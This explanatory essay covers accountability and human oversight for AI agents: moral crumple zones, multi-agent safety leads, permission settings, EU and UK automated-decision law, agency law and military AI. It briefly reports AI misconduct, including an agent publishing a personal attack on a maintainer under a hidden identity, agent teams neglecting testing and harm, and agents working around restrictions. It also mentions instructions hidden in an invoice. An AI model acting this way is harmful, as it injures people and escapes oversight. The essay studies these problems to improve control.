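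Nguyen and colleagues consider some arrangements so diffuse that nobody can be held accountable unless the arrangement itself changes. Their example is an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. After a volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer. It used a human-seeming identity, and nobody could identify its operator for over a week. Nguyen and colleagues based their framework on 15 papers and the interviews, so it shows how accountability can fail but not how often it does.

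A company can mostly solve the problem of diffuse responsibility by naming one person who answers for the automated reviewer's rules, sees its error rate and can switch it off. It is harder to remove the distance between that person and each decision. Managers also answer for staff decisions they did not foresee, but they can question the employee, who is accountable too. If a supplier asks why an automated reviewer blocked its bill, the person who wrote the rules may be able to say only how often the reviewer is right. The argument is therefore a good reason to have a person decide when someone is owed an individual explanation, such as before the company ends a long-standing contract, but not to have a person approve every stationery bill.

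Some users already make a similar distinction. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Anthropic's automated reviewer. An engineer at Nuro uses it for all coding, but personally checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set it not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto checks each action on live infrastructure by hand because "you're still responsible for what happens". Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they are not a representative sample.

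### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a human approver can even make accountability worse, if the person takes the blame for a system they could barely control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation instead of the person.

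One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a key tank. Misleading readings led the operators to believe that too much water was flowing, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

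Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, attention quickly turned to the safety driver, who had looked down. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was disabled while the software was driving.

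Elish does not deny that these operators made mistakes, but objects that blame stopped with them. Blame does not always stop with the operators. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The operators' only sign of a fault was patients' reports of pain, and investigators had already traced the problem to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of it. Elish studied public perceptions, mostly in the United States, and a handful of famous accidents cannot show how often blame stops with operators.

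The finance manager could be in the same position. Suppose the manager approves a forged bill late in the afternoon, after 150 other requests. A fair investigation would show several competent people the same screen for the same few seconds. If most of them also approved the bill, the main fault would lie with whoever designed the process and set the workload, but the manager would be more to blame if most of them noticed the forgery.

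*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) states that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if they have real discretion as well as something to fear from punishment. People in a moral crumple zone can fear punishment but lack that discretion. The finance manager therefore needs the power to refuse a request, send it back for more information or stop the agent when requests arrive too fast. The chief financial officer also needs real authority. If only the software supplier can change the agent's settings, the officer has what Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility, a formal duty without the authority to intervene.

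### Diffusion of responsibility in agent teams

Responsibility can also lapse between AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight coding agents. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

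With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' software caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for two weaker ones. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a company cannot predict how safely a team will act by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

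Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often and were more likely to ignore harm outside their own part of the work. About 84% of the gap was explained by whether anyone tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviours appeared on the news task, but they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

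On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, and neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one agent as safety lead, with power to change any file, worked much better, raising the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 points over an ordinary team. When the managing agent also wrote a safety specification for the whole system, the gain was 32 points. Without the specification, the lead was less reliable with two of the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

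The safety lead was an AI agent, so nobody could punish it, but giving it a duty to check still improved the results. It can therefore be useful to give an agent this duty, even though a person remains accountable. If the invoice company uses separate agents to read bills, update supplier records and make payments, it could have one of them check each payment all the way from the supplier's letter to the bank. That agent would need the power to hold a payment, and the finance manager would still approve large ones.

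### Who controls the rules

All these arrangements depend on rules that somebody can edit, and the agent should not be able to edit them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientists who use coding agents, lets an agent edit files in the user's project without asking, but always asks before the agent writes elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter the agent's own permissions. In *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend themselves, an agent can grant authority to the agents it creates but never to itself.

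Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, is more concerned with the people who configure agents. An agent with no ambitions of its own, Shariff argues, is a perfect instrument for whoever controls its design. This is a little too confident about agents, which have sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. But the point about people holds, and Shariff proposes three questions to find out who has this power:

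- Who writes or approves the agent's objective?
- Who sets the boundaries of what it may do?
- Who controls the records it consults to determine whether it has authority to act?

For the invoice agent, the chief financial officer sets the objective and shares control of the limits with the managing director. The people who can change the records the agent relies on are easier to overlook. The agent may pay an invoice that matches a purchase order, so anyone who can create purchase orders can make a false invoice payable. Whoever maintains the supplier database could backdate a new bank account to make it look 30 days old. Neither person appears in the table of five rights, yet either could help send €2,000 to a thief without breaking any limit.

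Shariff recommends that someone independent, such as an internal auditor or a board committee, audit the power to configure agents, because the department that builds the agents benefits if nobody looks closely. Shariff also proposes a score for how far a company's actual practice differs from its written rules. Before the company uses the score to set an agent's permissions, a business manager has to confirm that the written policy is current, an engineer has to confirm that the evidence is complete, and a compliance or audit officer has to confirm that the intended use is proportionate. Shariff has not tested any of this. These checks would also be a lot of work for a €50 limit, so a company might reserve them for its most consequential grants of authority.

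### Standing permissions and vendor defaults

In Anthropic's Claude Code, users, administrators and the vendor can each change the rules. A user who tires of approving commands can write a rule that allows some of them without approval. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule. It found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules allowing programs such as Python. These rules are nearly as broad, because Python can run almost any instruction.

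Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Users may not have realized how much they were allowing. A rule that allows all Python programs, for example, covers thousands of future actions the user has not seen. In terms of the five rights, someone entitled to approve one action has made a new grant. If the invoice company's finance manager could click "don't ask again" on a payment, the manager could cancel the approval rule without the directors' signatures.

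Administrators can limit this by fixing the starting mode for a whole organisation, switching off the automated reviewer, or adding rules that block certain actions even when a user asks for them.

Anthropic, as the vendor, sets the default that applies when users and administrators haven't chosen one. On 7 August 2026, it announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start with the automated reviewer by default from 14 August. Users and administrators who had already chosen another default kept it, though some users would be asked whether to switch. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the reviewer would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans the following week. It promised to email administrators of Enterprise organisations before changing their default.

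While the reviewer is on, Claude Code suspends users' broadest standing permissions, such as a rule allowing all Python programs, because they would let commands bypass the reviewer. Turning on the reviewer therefore removes some of the authority users had given the agent, along with many approval prompts.

The new default probably makes an average user safer, judging by the evidence on catch rates, but that does not settle who should have made the decision. Users could switch back, but those who never looked at the setting got a new approver within a week of the announcement. Anthropic makes both the agent and the reviewer, ran or commissioned the main tests, and chose the default. Shariff warns that companies often audit their human approval rules but not vendor defaults or engineers' individual choices.

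A company can protect itself by setting the mode explicitly, even if it agrees with the default. It can also require a review of its authority matrix whenever a vendor changes its defaults. If the invoice company's supplier replaced manual approval with an automated reviewer, the matrix would still list the finance manager as approver, but the manager would no longer receive the requests.

### What say affected people should have

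An agent's mistake may harm suppliers, customers and strangers who hold none of the five rights. Kun argues that AI should be accountable to the people it affects, and compares those people with the English barons of 1215. Magna Carta let 25 elected barons hold the king to its terms, and any four of them could bring a complaint to him and demand redress. Kun's modern counterparts to the barons include regulators, voters and groups that commission audits and publish the results.

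In the invoice example, a right to challenge decisions suits suppliers better than a right to approve them, which would let a supplier approve its own bill. The company could tell suppliers that an agent handles their invoices, name a person who can correct mistakes, and promise an answer within two working days. That person needs the authority to release a payment, because a reply alone would not help a supplier who cannot pay its staff.

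Suppliers could also have a say in the rules. Before the company lets its agent delay payments to the last permitted day, it could ask its smaller suppliers what the delay would cost them. They need not have a veto, but the directors would learn about losses that do not appear in the company's accounts. The case for giving people a stronger say grows when they cannot go elsewhere. A supplier can look for another customer, whereas someone applying for a public benefit usually has only one office to deal with.

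People who have no business relationship with an agent's operator are harder to include. The volunteer whom the OpenClaw agent attacked had no contract with its operator and at first could not find out who the operator was. Agents that contact strangers should at least identify the organisation behind them and give the address of a person who can intervene.

Complaints also need checks, because a thief can pose as a supplier and demand an overdue payment. The rule about calling suppliers on an older phone number should apply to complaints, and the person who handles a complaint should not be able, alone, to both change the bank account and release the money.

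## What law and public policy require of human decision-makers

A company can rewrite its own authority matrix, but it must obey laws that reserve some decisions for people. A few of these laws specify who must approve an action. Others set a standard for a person's review, and many state only the principle that people should stay in control. None of the rules described here requires the invoice company to have a person approve an ordinary payment to another company.

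### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in this class. An agent that pays a company's suppliers would normally fall outside the class, but it would probably be included if the company also used it to rank job applicants.

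Article 14 of the Act governs how a developer designs a high-risk system. Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret its output correctly
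- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

An overseer can have all five abilities without approving anything in advance. Baum and Laux would call a person with a stop button a switch. Article 14 does not specify whether the system also needs a gate, but oversight must match the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could still decide that a stop button is not enough for fast, irreversible actions. The article also does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. Requiring overseers to be aware that they may over-rely on the system is a modest demand, since people in experiments have followed a faulty aid even after researchers warned them to check it.

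Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This comes close to naming an approver, since it specifies the number of people and their qualifications, though not their posts. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception removes the second check where it may matter most, because a false match in those fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

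The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that used an agent to rank applicants could not give this job to a trainee with no power to overrule the ranking. It could otherwise organise the work as it liked, and the article does not limit how many applications one person may review in an hour. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

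Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Suppliers of agents often replace the underlying model, and they will have to work out whether a new model counts as a significant change.

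If the invoice company operates in the EU, Article 4 of the AI Act already applies to it. Article 4 used to require every provider and deployer of AI to ensure that its staff knew enough about AI. Since July it has required them only to take measures that support this knowledge. The company should therefore give its finance manager some training, but the Act does not require the manager to pass a test.

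### When a score is the decision

EU data protection law is stricter for now, because its rule on automated decisions is in force. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so organisations must comply even if nobody complains.

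In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU limited how far organisations can use the word "solely" to avoid the rule. An organisation might otherwise add an employee who accepts whatever the software recommends, then claim that the software did not decide alone. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that lenders made the decisions.

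The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this conclusion rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* describes another of the judges' concerns, that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe them no explanation of the score, and the bank might be unable to give one.

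The judgment does not set how often a person must depart from a score before the decision counts as theirs. Counting departures would be a poor test, because even a careful loan officer would agree with an accurate score almost every time. A bank would get better evidence by planting cases in which the file contradicts the score.

Article 22 protects people, including self-employed suppliers, but not companies. Suppose the invoice agent rates a freelance photographer as a likely fraudster, and the finance manager blocks everyone with that rating. If the block cuts off most of the photographer's income, the agent's rating probably counts as the decision, even though the manager applied the block. European guidelines quoted in LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's councils, require human involvement to be meaningful and more than a "token gesture".

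In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for breaking the rule, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, and that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has appealed. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the software deactivated drivers with no human review between 2018 and 2022, so the case is a weak guide to how much review is enough. A 2023 ruling against Uber by the Amsterdam Court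 of Appeal is more useful on that point, because employees had taken some part in the deactivations it considered, and the court found their role little more than symbolic.

Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed weakening it, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft circulated among member states had dropped the proposal. The wider GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

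### Meaningful involvement in the UK, and Singapore's checkpoints

The UK has replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). *Rights of the data subject*, the chapter of the UK GDPR that contains the new rule, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may usually take such decisions, even significant ones, if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits.

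Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the UK regulator describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK company could let its agent block the photographer automatically and bring in a person only if the photographer objected. The company would not have to pay someone to approve hundreds of correct decisions, but the people affected would have to object to get a human review, and those who are busy or do not realise they can object may never get one.

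The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), has the most detailed standard of review among these rules. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant facts, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. Every decision has to be reviewed before the organisation applies it to the person, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count as human involvement.

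By this standard, a manager who reads a list of blocked suppliers every Friday is not meaningfully involved in the blocks, because they have already taken effect. A veto window would presumably count only if the manager considered the case before the window closed. The guidance gives an example that meets the standard, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

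The guidance also distinguishes making a decision from applying a fixed rule. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software applies the list, a person has made the decision. The same is true of the invoice company's €2,000 limit. But an agent that infers from a photographer's behaviour that their bills look fraudulent makes a decision itself, because it is evaluating a person.

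These criteria are not final. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the regulator still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. That guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the regulator also asked companies for evidence about AI agents by 20 November, including on logging and legal responsibility for an agent's use of personal data.

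Ministers can intervene more directly by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether a particular kind of human involvement is meaningful. They could use such regulations to rule out one-click approval or to accept it. Some clarity would help, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the concept inconsistently.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, from IMDA, is voluntary, and a company faces no penalty under the framework itself for disregarding it. It advises organisations to set checkpoints where a person approves an action, especially if the action is high-stakes or irreversible, and to audit whether this oversight works. The organisation chooses the approvers. The framework sorts cases by what the agent does, so it covers an €8,000 payment to a packaging company. The EU and UK rules on automated decisions don't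 cover that payment because they protect only individuals. Singapore's framework is therefore the closest of the three to an authority matrix.

### When an agent promises too much

Suppose the packaging supplier emails the invoice company to ask for an 8% price increase over the next year, and the agent replies "Agreed". Under the company's matrix, the agent may send only fixed wording about payment dates, but a fault let this email through. If the company spends €100,000 a year on packaging, the reply could cost it €8,000, even if no single payment exceeds €2,000.

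In common-law countries such as the US and the UK, the starting point is the law on human agents. An agent has actual authority when the principal's words or conduct give the agent reason to believe that the principal wants the act done. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. If a company gives someone the title of sales manager but privately forbids them to make a certain deal, it may still have to honour that deal with a customer who did not know of the restriction.

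These rules fit software imperfectly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, a computer program cannot be an agent because an agent must be a person. Courts can instead treat the program as the company's tool, and laws on electronic contracts tend to support that approach. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts such contracts, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. That condition leaves open the hardest question, which is when a program's unauthorised promise is attributable to the company.

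Singapore's Court of Appeal took a strict approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), holding that a currency exchange had no right to reverse trades made by software. After a fault on the exchange, trading programs had exchanged digital currencies at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had exploited the other's mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew, because the software did only what it was programmed to do. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, because its programmer may not know what it will agree to.

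The best-known case about a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, so it refused the refund. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

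The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer. That answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a binding contract, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

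California has since passed a law against a similar defence. From January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that important gaps in liability remain, especially for developers of AI models.

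The agent in the packaging example had no actual authority to accept the increase, so the supplier's case would depend on what the company had led the supplier to believe. The supplier would have a good argument if the company had introduced the agent as its purchasing contact or had honoured earlier price changes that the agent accepted. The matrix alone would not help the company, because the supplier has never seen it. The supplier's argument would be weak, however, if the company had told suppliers in writing that only the finance manager could agree prices. After *Moffatt*, it would be sensible to put that notice in every email the agent sends, not only on a web page.

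The company's later conduct can also bind it to the deal. If the finance manager reads the email and then pays the higher price for three months, a court may find that the company has ratified the deal, meaning that it accepted the promise afterwards. The manager should object in writing as soon as anyone notices the error. Even without a contract, the supplier might claim for losses such as the cost of stock it bought because it relied on the email.

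The supplier should not benefit if it knew of the mistake or caused it, for example by hiding instructions to the agent in an invoice. The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting has a rule for similar cases, which applies only in countries that enact it. By default, the law attributes a system's actions to the party that uses the system. But the other party cannot rely on an action the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

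Contract and agency law determines who bears the loss when nobody reviews the agent's emails. It does not require review, but it gives the company a financial reason to hold emails about prices until a person approves them.

### Decisions to use force

Military decisions are harder to fit into an approval chain because the harm is irreversible and there may be only seconds to act. Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons have used the term "meaningful human control" since the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, find that the term has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international humanitarian law. The United States has criticised it as too subjective to apply.

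In a philosophical account described by Liu and Xu, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the phrase more specific by setting two conditions. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and someone must own that process in a way that makes them responsible. A drone that kept attacking after its targets surrendered would fail the first condition, even if an officer had approved its launch.

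The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the type of target and how long the weapon operates. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive sets no minimum time for review.

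The directive is far more specific about who approves the weapon itself. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development begins. These weapons need a second approval before they enter service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Some defensive systems are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

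These approvals resemble standing permissions, because once senior officials approve a kind of weapon, commanders may use it many times. The officials can study test results for months, which a soldier under fire cannot do. But they cannot foresee everywhere the weapon will be used, so each attack still depends on the commander's judgement. The directive is internal policy, which the department can revise without a vote in Congress.

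In November 2024, President Joe Biden of the United States and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not specify who must approve their use, what human control involves or how to check compliance. It has some value as a public commitment by two rivals, and it rules out the clearest danger, a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself.

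A requirement for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover the information that the human receives. A president with minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system would control the decision but be badly misled about the facts. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review contained a broader commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. In December 2024, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human action.

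### A human approver without control

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that a state can keep an officer in charge of approvals and still lose much of its control to the company that supplies its AI. Suppose a model proposes three responses to an enemy movement and an officer chooses one. The officer can refuse all three, and the log shows a human decision. But if the supplier's latest update made the model less likely to propose a fourth response, the supplier has influenced the choice without giving an order. This is level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer narrows the options. The officer may not know which options the model left out.

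Wei and Shu define decision sovereignty as a state's control over which model outputs may inform which actions, how tasks move between models and reviewers, which model version is in use, the limits on its use, the records, and the final approval. A human approver gives the state control over only the final approval.

A supplier can weaken the other five without bad intentions. It may build its own restrictions into the model, change the model's behaviour in an update, or threaten to withdraw the service. It may also withhold information that the military needs to work out why the model refused a request. Over time, officers and procurement staff may come to expect only what the dominant product can do.

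Wei and Shu use a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as their main example. In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for national security. The two later disagreed about restrictions on the use of Anthropic's models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and by March 2026 the Pentagon was treating the company as a supply-chain risk.

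Wei and Shu propose making models replaceable. State-owned software would send each task to a model, apply the state's limits, keep the logs and require authorised people to approve consequential actions. Before buying a system, the military would ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Wei and Shu have not tested this design, and they withhold its internal methods as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot judge how well it would work.

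Replaceable models would solve the problem of withdrawal better than the problem of missing options. Two commercial models may be trained on similar data and omit the same response, so officers would also need to develop some options without AI. A visible refusal is easier to deal with than a missing option, because the officer knows it has happened.

State control and human control can also conflict. A supplier's refusal to support mass surveillance might protect people from their own government. Removing that restriction would increase the state's sovereignty but leave the public less protected. A state could also own every component of its system and still give its officers only three seconds to approve a strike. Wei and Shu's six elements help identify who holds power over a decision, but not whether they use it well.

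### Calls for permanent human control, and the case against regulation

On 30 November 2026, UK prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office warned of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

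For now this is a principle, and an agreement would have to specify which decisions it covers. The invoice company already complies if "control" means that people can always withdraw an agent's authority, but almost no company that uses agents complies if it means that a person approves every action. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law, so a detailed domestic standard is unlikely soon.

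US President Donald Trump, by contrast, told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month, according to Reuters, he accepted the idea of guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

The argument from competition is that a country that slows its own companies gives an advantage to rivals that do not. This argument is strongest against broad rules that delay harmless uses, and much weaker against a rule for nuclear weapons, where both rivals have an interest in avoiding an accidental launch and have already endorsed the same principle.

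The EU's experience supports a more practical objection. In its July amendment, the EU attributes the delay to the high-risk rules to late technical standards and unfinished national supervision, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies would have had to meet requirements before anyone had settled how to demonstrate compliance. This is a good reason to prepare standards before setting deadlines, but it does not show that the requirements are wrong.

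A law that requires human approval could also make some decisions worse. In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so replacing it with a person would have let more of them through. Legislators could avoid this by requiring organisations to measure how many harmful actions their approval process catches, whether the reviewer is a person or a machine. They could then require human decisions only where someone is owed a hearing or where force might be used.
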